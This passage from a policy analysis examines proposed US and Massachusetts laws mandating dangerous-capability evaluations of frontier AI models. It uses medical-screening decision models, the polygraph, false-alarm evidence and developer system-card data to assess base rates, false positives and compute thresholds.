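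The same criticism applies to Massachusetts, where developers might have to hire evaluators before the state has said who is competent to be one. Under Senate No. 3224, the evaluation duty starts on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The attorney general has a year from the law's effective date to develop a plan that includes standards for qualified evaluators, help for new evaluation groups and possibly a licensing system. The attorney general may also publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on their record of finding material risks, but the profession is new and its members have no such record yet.

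The FRONTIER Act handles the sequence better. Its assessment duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organization with capacity to do the work, and the Government Accountability Office would report annually on how many assessors exist and whether they can meet demand. But the duty would never begin if no organization qualified, and a single qualified organization could start the one-year period for every developer. A blood service would normally want more than one laboratory able to run a test before making it compulsory.

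In both bills the developer hires the evaluator and would ordinarily pay. Senate No. 3224 allows payment at reasonable market rates only if the state hasn't set up another source of funding, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The evaluator must certify its independence and disclose its funding and other recent work for the developer. It must also have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer. A small evaluation group that earns most of its income from two or three AI companies would have difficulty meeting this requirement. A common fund, which the attorney general could arrange and the developers could still pay for, would be a cleaner solution.

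The federal licensing rules would probably lead to more false alarms. An assessor must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. There is no equivalent penalty for false alarms. A cautious assessor would therefore list every weakness it could think of, much as a doctor who fears being sued orders another scan. The bill reduces this pressure by making licensed assessors immune from almost all lawsuits over the disasters their work was meant to prevent, but they would still fear losing their licences.

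Government testers avoid some of these conflicts but need public money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's evaluation body, has a budget of about $15 million, which one proposal would raise to $100 million. The UK AI Security Institute has been running on around £66 million a year, several times CAISI's present budget, in a country with far fewer frontier developers. The smallest company that could count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, more than 200 times CAISI's budget. Testers also need access to models and enough computing power to bring out the models' full ability. A compulsory government evaluation of every frontier model on $15 million a year would probably be superficial, and superficial tests are the most likely to give false reassurance.

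### Objections from developers

OpenAI opposes the Massachusetts provision because it says the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help defend against the dangers the bill targets, and because it wants every state to follow the Illinois approach. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

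The delay argument is relatively weak against Senate No. 3224, which does not make a release wait for an evaluator. Releases could still be delayed because engineers would spend time answering evaluators' questions every four months, and a company might hold back a launch to avoid releasing a model shortly before a critical report. These delays matter, but they are mostly under the developer's control. The argument is much stronger against a rule like the AI Threat Prevention Act, under which defenders would have to do without a useful tool until testing was finished. A short deadline for the testers, or early access for people who defend hospitals and power grids, would partly address that problem.

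Fowler's comparison with cars is a fair description, but it gives his conclusion less support. Checking the brake lights is enough when engineers already know how brakes fail and which parts to look at. Researchers don't know this about frontier models, and they won't learn it from auditing paperwork. Looking inside the engine every few months is expensive, but for a new kind of engine it may be the only inspection worth much.

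The complaint about inconsistent state laws is stronger. If fifty states required different intervals, definitions and evaluators, the cost of screening would multiply, but few additional dangerous models would be found. State Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the Massachusetts provision, partly agrees. He says in Moberg (2026), *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, that regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards. Anthropic has also urged states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard, and Ryan quotes it calling the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

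Rules can be uniform without being lenient, although OpenAI's position combines the two. Every state could adopt the Massachusetts rules, or Congress could set a national standard. The FRONTIER Act would do the latter by barring states from imposing their own substantive requirements on developers for third-party auditing, risk disclosure and incident reporting. If both measures passed, the federal one would displace most of the Massachusetts scheme. This could reduce testing of developers that Massachusetts covered but whose revenue was below $5 billion, because they would need only an annual compliance audit and no longer a regular independent evaluation.

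A state scheme that lasted only a year or two might still be useful as a pilot. Health services often try a screening programme in one region before they extend it to a whole country. A Massachusetts pilot could show how long an evaluation takes, how often evaluators disagree with developers and whether anyone acts on the reports. Ideally, a bill creating a pilot would set out how officials will judge it, as the newer screening criteria call for. Senate No. 3224 provides for rating the evaluators but not for finding out whether the evaluations reduced risk.

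The industry is divided on whether the requirements are acceptable. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* puts Google on OpenAI's side of the dispute. Anthropic's support is fairly good evidence that one large developer could bear the burden, but weaker evidence about companies with fewer staff or less interest in safety research. OpenAI accepts compulsory government evaluation in its blueprint, so it seems to object to the Massachusetts provision mainly over who tests, how often and under how many sets of rules. The provision needs the agreement of both the House and Governor Maura Healey. Her administration is trying to attract AI companies, and she left the safeguards out of her original economic development proposal.

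### Why drug-style approval fits poorly

Supporters of a power to block often point to medicines, which companies can't sell until a regulator has approved them. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined this model in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. They argue that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly because the regulated product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread from one system or user to others, and many parties share in building and deploying a model. They don't rule approval out, and expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could overcome some of these difficulties.

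The definition of the product is the most awkward of these for a legislator. A pill's chemistry stays the same after approval, but a developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or let customers adapt it. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require a new assessment of catastrophic risk after a "substantial modification", such as a new fine-tuning option or the release of the weights. The definition is partly circular, because a change counts only if it is significant enough to make an assessment necessary. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to regulation. Loose criteria could let a model change a great deal without a new assessment, while strict ones could have developers reporting minor updates every week.

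Uncertainty about harm is an equally serious problem. A drug regulator can ask a company to show, in a trial with an agreed outcome, that patients do better on the drug, but no AI developer can run a trial that shows its model won't contribute to a catastrophe. A regulator who demanded that proof would block every model, and one who accepted the absence of bad test results might approve nearly all of them. The Massachusetts provision largely avoids this problem because developers don't need evaluators' permission to release a model. The FRONTIER Act avoids it in ordinary cases, but its emergency power raises the same problem whenever an assessor reports a danger that nobody has yet seen cause harm.

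The emergency power would also be hard to apply to risks that spread. An order would cover modified versions of a suspended model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, since developers often use such training to pass abilities from one model to another. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. An unrelated company that had already trained a model on those outputs would seem not to be bound unless the Secretary issued it a separate order. If that company were too small for the top tier, no licensed assessor would have examined its model.

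## Models of when universal screening does more good than harm

Extending licensed assessment to smaller companies would close that gap, but assessors would then spend much of their time on models that are almost certainly harmless. Health services face a similar choice when they consider screening younger people, which would find a few more cases but alarm many more people who were never ill. Decision models show when the extra cases are worth the extra false alarms. The real numbers for AI have to come from counts and experiments, but decision models show which numbers matter most.

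### How often a flag is right

Let p be the base rate, Se the test's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Of all the models that a regulator screens, the test correctly flags a share p·Se and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)·(1 − Sp). Bayes' rule divides the correct flags by all the flags:

Positive predictive value = p·Se ÷ [p·Se + (1 − p)·(1 − Sp)]

A hypothetical test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones. If a regulator applies it to 100 frontier models, 10 of them dangerous, it flags 8 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones, so a flag is right 47% of the time. If the regulator instead applies it to 1,000 models of all kinds, 10 of them dangerous, it flags 8 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones. A flag is then right only 7.5% of the time, although the test's error rates are the same.

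When a disease is rare, even an accurate test can produce more false positives than true ones. Shaywitz (2026), in *The Other Side of Bayes*, gives the textbook example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is 99% sensitive and 99% specific. Screening 10,000 people produces about 10 true positives and 100 false ones. Testing for many conditions at once makes a false positive more likely. Shaywitz cites a calculation in which a healthy person who takes 10,000 independent genetic tests, each with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, has a better than 60% chance of at least one false alarm. Similarly, an AI mandate that covered ten capabilities, with independent tests that each cleared 90% of harmless models, would wrongly flag about 65% of harmless models for at least one capability. This is a good reason to keep the list of capabilities short.

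### When a screen pays for itself

A low predictive value doesn't by itself condemn a test. Burnt toast sets off most smoke alarms, and people sensibly keep them because checking the kitchen costs nothing. Whether to screen depends on what each correct flag gains and what each wrong one costs. Per model screened, the benefits exceed the costs if

p·Se·(E·L − G) − (1 − p)·(1 − Sp)·F − C > 0

L is the expected harm from a dangerous model if nobody responds to it, and E is the share of that harm that a response averts. G is the cost of responding to a dangerous model, F is the cost of a false positive, and C is the cost of the test. The first term covers dangerous models that the test flags, and the second covers harmless models that it flags. Every model incurs C. Missed models and correctly cleared ones add nothing beyond C, assuming that people treat them as they would have without a test.

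For the imaginary test, let F and G both equal 1 and let C equal 0.1, so one unit is the loss from putting a safeguard on a harmless model. These values are illustrative, not estimates.

| | 100 frontier models | 1,000 models of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 1% |
| Dangerous models flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Dangerous models missed | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless models flagged | 9 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 7.5% |
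| Cost of false alarms plus testing | 9 + 10 = 19 | 99 + 100 = 199 |
| Screening pays if E·L exceeds | about 3.4 | about 25.9 |

In the frontier group, 8 correct flags must offset 19 units of cost, so each must gain about 2.4 units after its own response cost of 1. In the wider group, they must offset 199 units. Which models are screened therefore matters more here than the quality of the test. Even a perfect test applied to all 1,000 models would need an E·L of 11 to break even, more than three times what the mediocre test needs on frontier models alone.

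A wide mandate can also show a net benefit overall even if extending it to more models does none. Suppose the 1,000 models consist of the original 100 frontier models and 900 others. All ten dangerous models are already in the frontier group, so widening the mandate adds 900 tests and 90 false alarms and finds no more dangerous models. The 1,000-model programme could still show a net benefit if E·L were, for example, 30, and a legislator who saw only that total might approve it. The decision to widen the mandate should depend on whether testing the extra 900 models does more good than harm.

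If the response does not work, E is zero and the condition can't hold. Even a perfect test would lose p·G + C per model, because the regulator would pay for the test and then for a useless response. If the response averts half the harm, L must be twice as large as it would be with a perfect response. Sensitivity is multiplied by E, so a weakness in either reduces the value of the other.

Test developers often report only a test's accuracy. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, object that doctors can't tell from accuracy whether to use a test, and ask which test to choose when a new one has better specificity but worse sensitivity. AI evaluators would face the same question if they could raise the specificity of the test above from 90% to 95% by letting its sensitivity fall from 80% to 75%. Among the 100 frontier models, the change would on average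 wrongly flag 4.5 fewer harmless models and miss 0.5 more dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only if E·L is below 10. Among the 1,000 models, it would wrongly flag 49.5 fewer harmless ones and be worthwhile for any E·L below 100.

### What voluntary testing already catches

A mandate should be credited only with preventing harm that would have happened without it. Suppose developers' own testing would already have found and dealt with 6 of the 8 dangerous frontier models. If the mandate repeated every test and added all 9 false alarms, it would have to recover 19 units from only 2 additional models, and E·L would need to exceed 10.5. If regulators instead accepted adequate voluntary tests and examined only the untested models, the threshold for E·L would stay at 3.4, provided the untested models were dangerous as often as the rest.

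Models that would go untested without a mandate may be dangerous more often than tested ones, because careless developers may be the ones who skip tests, or less often, because the most capable models tend to come from large companies that already run them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators before deployment, but that these evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. That suggests a mandate could gain more by improving existing tests than by adding new ones. If better access raised sensitivity from 50% to 80% without extra false alarms, screening would find three more dangerous models per 100 frontier models. At an added cost of 0.1 per model, the better access would be worthwhile once E·L exceeded about 4.3.

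### Counting the harm once

The formula also requires a consistent definition of "dangerous". Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, found that doctors can count the same harm twice when they define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. Their example is a recurrent blood clot, where the clot on the scan is both the diagnosis and the harm.

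An AI regulator could easily make this mistake. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous capability, and one in 1,000 of those models leads to a disaster that causes a loss of 10,000 units. If "dangerous" means having the capability, p is 0.1 and L is 10. If it means that the model will lead to disaster, p is 0.0001 and L is 10,000. Both pairs give the same expected loss per model. Combining the small p with the small L counts the rarity of misuse twice and makes screening look a thousand times less valuable than it is, while combining the large p with the large L ignores that rarity. Regulators who had to apply the bills' term "catastrophic risk" would need to be careful about which pair they were using.

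The definition by capability suits screening better. It also correctly accounts for overdiagnosis in L, which is then an average over all models with the capability, including those that nobody would have misused.

### Test, treat everyone or do neither

This way of reasoning comes largely from two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In their classic model, a doctor who is uncertain of the diagnosis should treat the patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Djulbegovic and colleagues rewrite this threshold to include the treatment's effectiveness. As effectiveness falls towards zero, the threshold rises without limit, and eventually even a certain diagnosis doesn't justify treatment.

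*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of a test and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two.

For AI, treating without testing means putting the safeguard on every model in the class, which yields p·(E·L − G) − (1 − p)·F per model. With the imaginary test and an E·L of 10, screening does better than either safeguarding every model or doing nothing when the base rate is between about 2.7% and 29.6%. The frontier group's base rate of 10% is inside this range. The wider group's base rate of 1% is below it, so a regulator should neither screen nor safeguard those models.

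Vickers and colleagues show the same pattern in real patients. They studied 740 men whose blood tests had led doctors to recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer, about a quarter of whom had cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy did better than biopsying everyone, but only for men who would refuse a biopsy if their risk of cancer was below 10%. A man who would accept a biopsy at a lower risk should have one without using the model.

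Legislators usually compare a proposal for mandatory testing with doing nothing, but they should therefore also compare it with requiring the safeguard for everyone. The universal requirement tends to do better when the safeguard imposes little burden. In the frontier example with E·L at 10, cutting F and G from 1 to 0.1 makes universal safeguards worth about 0.90 per model, compared with about 0.68 for screening. Good security for model weights might be such a safeguard for the largest developers. Tests are more useful for deciding on burdensome responses, such as keeping a model off the market, that nobody would want to impose on every developer.

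### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) contains the best-known security calculation of this type. It assumes 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which was better than the research gave reason to expect. If examiners set the test to catch most spies, it would catch 8, but 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. Setting it to limit false alarms would reduce the number of loyal employees who fail to 39, but 8 of the ten spies would pass.

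About 0.5% of the employees who failed the test would be spies at the sensitive setting, and 4.9% at the strict one. The strict setting would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without testing them would classify 99.9% correctly. Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one would catch six more spies and produce 1,559 more false alarms, or about 260 for each additional spy caught.

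The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees. It noted that doctors occasionally screen for very rare conditions, but in those cases either the test is far more accurate than a polygraph or a better follow-up test exists. The polygraph had no such follow-up. The Department of Energy later cut the number of employees subject to its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Narrowing the group makes sense if spies are more likely to hold the most sensitive jobs, or can do more damage there. But it would not have been enough to justify the imaginary programme. If 1,000 employees in sensitive posts included five of the ten spies, the test's sensitive setting would catch four of them and fail about 159 loyal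 employees.

A frontier AI screen has two advantages. The base rate may be much higher than one in 1,000, and 9 or even 99 false alarms are few enough for experts to investigate each one. If a second test had the same accuracy as the first and made its errors independently, using it on the flagged models would raise the predictive value from 47% to about 88%. Of the 17 flagged frontier models, it would on average flag 6.4 dangerous models and 0.9 harmless ones again. But it would also wrongly clear an average of 1.6 dangerous models that the first test had caught.

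It is difficult to find a second test whose errors are independent of the first's. Shaywitz argues that repeated or complementary tests can overcome much of the problem of screening for rare diseases, and describes an extra blood test for prostate cancer that, in one trial's data, would have cut biopsies by 28% while delaying the detection of 4% of clinically significant cancers. But researchers had also hoped that measuring how fast a man's prostate-specific antigen was rising would improve on measuring its level, and it added little. Similarly, a second set of multiple-choice virology questions would probably add little to the first, while a controlled study with human novices would add much more because it would have different weaknesses.

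The polygraph committee also warned against trusting accuracy figures from easier settings. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and the examinees had no training in beating the test. Real spies would have the motive and resources to learn how. Likewise, an AI evaluation that performs well on models researchers built to have a capability may do worse on a model whose developer or training has made the capability harder to detect.

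The committee thought that polygraphs might deter some people and prompt others to confess, even if the machine was not very accurate. The net-benefit formula leaves out such effects. A developer who expects an outside test may install a safeguard beforehand. The test would then find no dangerous model, and the formula would count no benefit. The benefit is real, but it depends on developers believing that the test works, and may not last if they discover that it doesn't.

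### How detection changes as models improve

The calculations so far treat sensitivity as a fixed number. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, let it vary with how dangerous a model is. They place danger on a single scale and give a set of tests a detection rate, r(y), at each level y, calling r the test sensitivity function. The rate is high at levels where evaluators have good tests and low where they have few or poor ones. Evaluators estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any of their tests detects.

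Suppose a model's true level has passed a threshold that a regulator cares about. The tests fail to reveal the crossing with probability

exp[−∫ r(u) du], integrating from the threshold to the model's true level

The probability of a miss therefore falls as the model moves further past the threshold, and it falls faster where the tests are better. If r is constant, the probability is exp(−r × distance past the threshold).

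Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one level per time step. They compare a good set of tests with one whose detection rate is a quarter as high. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. The good tests detect the crossing after half a time step on average. The weaker tests take about one and a half steps when they detect it, and they miss it in just under 10% of cases. Even the weaker tests do fairly well because there are some at every level.

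If both detection rates fall to 0.1 above level 6, as they might if evaluators lacked the money to write harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the good tests and 40% for the weaker ones. If the regulator also places the threshold above level 6, each set of tests misses the crossing more than 80% of the time. But if evaluators put all their effort into the hardest tests, they learn little about how fast models are approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests for the most severe dangers and tests for those just beyond what current models can do.

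They also simulate competition between developers. Investment in new tests starts high and falls as commercial pressure grows. The early tests keep the danger estimates accurate for a while. Then the models outgrow the tests, and the estimates fall behind the actual danger just after the models pass the threshold. The earlier accuracy may make this more dangerous, since officials will have learned to trust the tests.

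This helps to estimate sensitivity, one term of the net-benefit formula. One level past the threshold, the good tests have a sensitivity of about 86% and the weaker ones about 39%. If sensitivity were 39% instead of 80%, the frontier screen would need an E·L of about 5.8, up from 3.4, for its benefits to outweigh its harms. Bova and colleagues also assume that repeating a test gives the same result, so running old tests every 120 days would reveal nothing new about an unchanged model. New tests could reveal more, as could old tests on a more capable model. A law that fixed the testing interval but didn't require the tests to be updated would therefore achieve fairly little.

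However, the model can't show whether screening is worthwhile, because it has no false positives. Bova and colleagues assume that a test for a level of danger above an AI system's true level always comes back negative, so evaluators can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it, and extra tests can only help. They acknowledge that false positives are plausible, and that they could not yet work out detection rates from the evaluations published by Apollo Research and METR, two organizations that test frontier models. They also leave out the harm a dangerous AI system does and the cost of responding to it.

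### Do catastrophic stakes settle the question?

A supporter of mandates might argue that if an AI model could help someone start a pandemic that killed millions, L would far exceed the harm from any false alarm, so almost any screen would be worth having. The formula partly supports this. If E·L were 1,000, the imaginary test would break even at a base rate of about one dangerous model in 4,000.

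The benefit depends on L, the size of the harm, multiplied by E, the fraction of it that the response averts. Averting 1% of a harm of 100,000 units still prevents 1,000 units, so advocates don't need a very good safeguard, but they do need some evidence that it lowers the risk. A rule that delayed a tool for finding software flaws might hinder defenders more than attackers, who could use another model. E would then be negative, and a larger L would make the mandate more harmful.

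Very high stakes also favour blanket safeguards over tests. In the frontier example, safeguarding every model is better than screening when E·L exceeds about 36.5. The test clears 83 models, 2 of which are dangerous, and if the catastrophe is bad enough, a 2.4% chance of it is too high to leave a cleared model unprotected. For the 1,000-model group, the threshold is about 396.5. Someone who believes that E·L is in the thousands should ask for safeguards on every frontier model, with tests used to check the safeguards or to decide on something more drastic.

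Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion from the developer's side. When a model has produced no harmful output on a set of test prompts, the evidence needed to justify releasing it depends on how much worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as not. The clean result must then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. To distinguish an unsafe model that gives harmful output on 1% of prompts from an acceptable one that does so half as often, testers need 915 independent prompts. If the unsafe model's rate is 0.01%, and the acceptable model's is again half that, they need 92,097. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

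The problem is less severe for skilled testers. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign reduces the odds of danger ninefold. Three independent failed campaigns would be enough to reach the factor of 100. If each campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models and still 90% of unsafe ones, a failure would be much less informative. High stakes therefore favor running fewer and better tests.

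### When false alarms cost safety

False alarms can cause deaths, but the argument from catastrophe counts them only as an expense. The clearest evidence comes from American tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%, other things being equal. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer warning times, so forecasters could not have saved lives by issuing more warnings and accepting more errors.

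*Cry Wolf Effect*, however, casts doubt on the idea that false alarms make the public complacent. It draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The casualty data deserve more weight because people may not know or admit that they ignore warnings, but areas with many false alarms could differ from others in ways the analysis missed. AI regulators are a smaller and more expert audience than people deciding whether to take shelter, but they could still come to dismiss flags if nine in ten were wrong.

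This changes the argument, because costs to safety grow along with the stakes. Let each false alarm raise expected catastrophic harm by a share f of L, for example by distracting evaluators or depriving defenders of a tool. Let each missed model raise it by a share a of L because people trust the clean result and relax. When L is very large, the ordinary costs hardly matter. L then cancels from both sides, and the frontier screen reduces catastrophic harm only if

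8E > 9f + 2a

For the 1,000-model group, screening does more good than harm when 8E > 99f + 2a. If the safeguard averts half the harm and nobody relaxes, f can be as high as 44% for the frontier screen but only about 4% for the wider one. A larger catastrophe would not change these limits.

The value of a depends on how much safety people infer from a pass. The polygraph committee feared that overconfidence would lead agencies to neglect other security measures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) makes a related criticism of AI regulation. Because engineers understand the physics of crashes, they know that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI models, so a good benchmark score gives no firm assurance about behaviour outside the benchmark. Regulators could limit the damage by having assessors report what they tested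 and how hard they tried, and by barring developers from advertising the result as a certificate of safety.

A mandate on one party can also change how much safety work others do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist who adapts it. When the regulator sets a weak minimum for the specialist alone, the final product can end up less safe than with no rule, possibly because the creator leaves safety work to the specialist. Most proposals for capability screening put the main duty on the creator, so this result is a reason not to place a weak mandate on the specialist alone, but hardly an objection to mandates in general.

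Screening uses specialists who could do other work. Suppose a few dozen of them can either evaluate models or help DNA companies check suspicious orders. A more severe catastrophe (a higher L) raises the value of both jobs by the same proportion, so a regulator would need to know which job averts the larger share of the harm.

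## Counts of dangerous capabilities, incidents and existing tests

The worked examples assumed that one frontier model in ten was dangerous. Developers' reports suggest a much higher share among the newest models. The share depends heavily on which threshold a developer uses and which models a regulator counts.

### Models that reached a threshold

Large developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Most developers use a series of thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model as "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or do all the engineering without people. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in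 many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar pair of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

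| Model | Released | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out serious help with biological weapons |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | High in biology |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | August 2025 | High in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Reached the cyber alert threshold, but not the critical level |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | High in cybersecurity |
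| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High in both |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1 but not CB-2; Anthropic's strongest cyber capabilities so far |

Several of these ratings are precautionary. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports only that the company could not rule out the capability, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology because it passed the threshold on three of four tests, but it passed one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. On that test, which covers hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, against an expert baseline of 80%, and counting refusals raised its score to 90%. This scoring is a sensible way to avoid missing a dangerous model, but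 it produces more positives than a stricter count would. Trials with people are needed to determine whether such a result means real danger.

The companies' thresholds may also differ. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set off an early warning for cyber capability without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. On a general capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 156.1, but only GPT-5.4 counts as positive for cybersecurity. Gemini may be worse at hacking, since the index measures general ability, but the companies may also have set different thresholds. A regulator would need a common threshold to count models with dangerous capabilities reliably.

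### The base rate depends on the denominator

Every OpenAI and Anthropic model in the table is positive in at least one domain at the lower thresholds, so the base rate among the newest flagship models is probably well above half and could be close to 100%. The base rate is much lower at the higher thresholds, where only Astra is positive in cybersecurity and no model in the table is positive in biology.

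Governments have tested perhaps 15 frontier systems a year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the total at more than 30 systems studied by the end of its second year. CAISI, its American counterpart, has tested some of the same models, so adding the two institutes' totals would count those models twice.

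The number of models released is far larger. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 53 cards, 27 of which the company published or updated in 2026. At least 14 of those 27 cover systems that handle images, sound, video, robots or text search, and some others cover small models meant for phones or narrow tasks. The number of downloadable models hosted on Hugging Face passed one million in 2024. Even if a hundred of those were dangerous, the base rate would be one in 10,000, far below the level at which the imaginary test was worth using.

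Most models on Hugging Face are adaptations of other models, so their risks are closely related. If one open-weight model has a dangerous ability, hundreds of adapted copies may inherit it. A regulator could test the original model thoroughly before its release, then test only the copies trained for a purpose such as hacking.

### When almost every result is positive

A regulator learns little from a test that nearly every flagship model fails. In the earlier example with E·L at 10, it was better to put the safeguard on every model once the base rate passed about 30%. The World Health Organization takes the same approach to intestinal worms. Where at least a fifth of children carry them, it recommends treating all the children regularly without testing each one, because the drugs are cheap and safe. By that reasoning, a law could require misuse filters and good security for every flagship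 model, and drop the test at the lower threshold.

Tests for the higher thresholds remain informative because they could at least distinguish a model that had made a large advance from one that had not. OpenAI gave Astra four tests for Critical capability in biology, and it fell short on all of them. In one, it had to predict how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. It scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600 and about the same as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. In another, it had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. The best Astra version scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75, which OpenAI set partly by surveying 14 outside experts and calls preliminary.

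Developers have been adding capability levels as models pass the old ones. Google DeepMind (2025) defined the critical levels in Google's framework more precisely, and in April 2026 Google added a further set of "tracked" levels. A threshold fixed in a statute could not be updated in this way as models improve.

Regulators can also learn something new by testing the cheaper models and open-weight models just behind the frontier, since some have reached the lower thresholds and others haven't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates all three models High in both domains, including Luna, the cheapest, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* gives the revised Sol and Luna the same ratings. Luna therefore needs the same category of safeguard as the flagship, which few people would have guessed from its price.

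### Training compute as the counterpart of age

Health services invite people to breast or bowel screening by age, because age is easy to check and risk rises with it. AI laws use training compute in the same way. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ operations, and the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier starts at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate a model's compute before they train it, so they know whether the rule will apply.

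The analogy fails over time because the risk of cancer at a given age changes slowly, whereas the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year. Epoch AI's figures show how much this difference matters.

| Model | Training operations | Capabilities index | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | Yes | No |
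| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

GPT-4 is above the lower compute threshold, but Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores 22 points higher, is below it. If Epoch's estimate is right, GPT-5 is below the higher threshold, even though OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* treats its reasoning version as High in biology. Epoch describes its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, so the GPT-5 example could be wrong. The figures for the two Chinese models are firmer, and both are well below 10²⁵.

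Claude Opus 4, the earliest positive in the list of declared thresholds, scores 143.4 on the index. At least five open-weight models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations score higher, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. If Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, a selection rule that excludes these models without a test is hard to defend. Their scores don't prove that any of them could help with a biological weapon, because general ability and biological ability can diverge.

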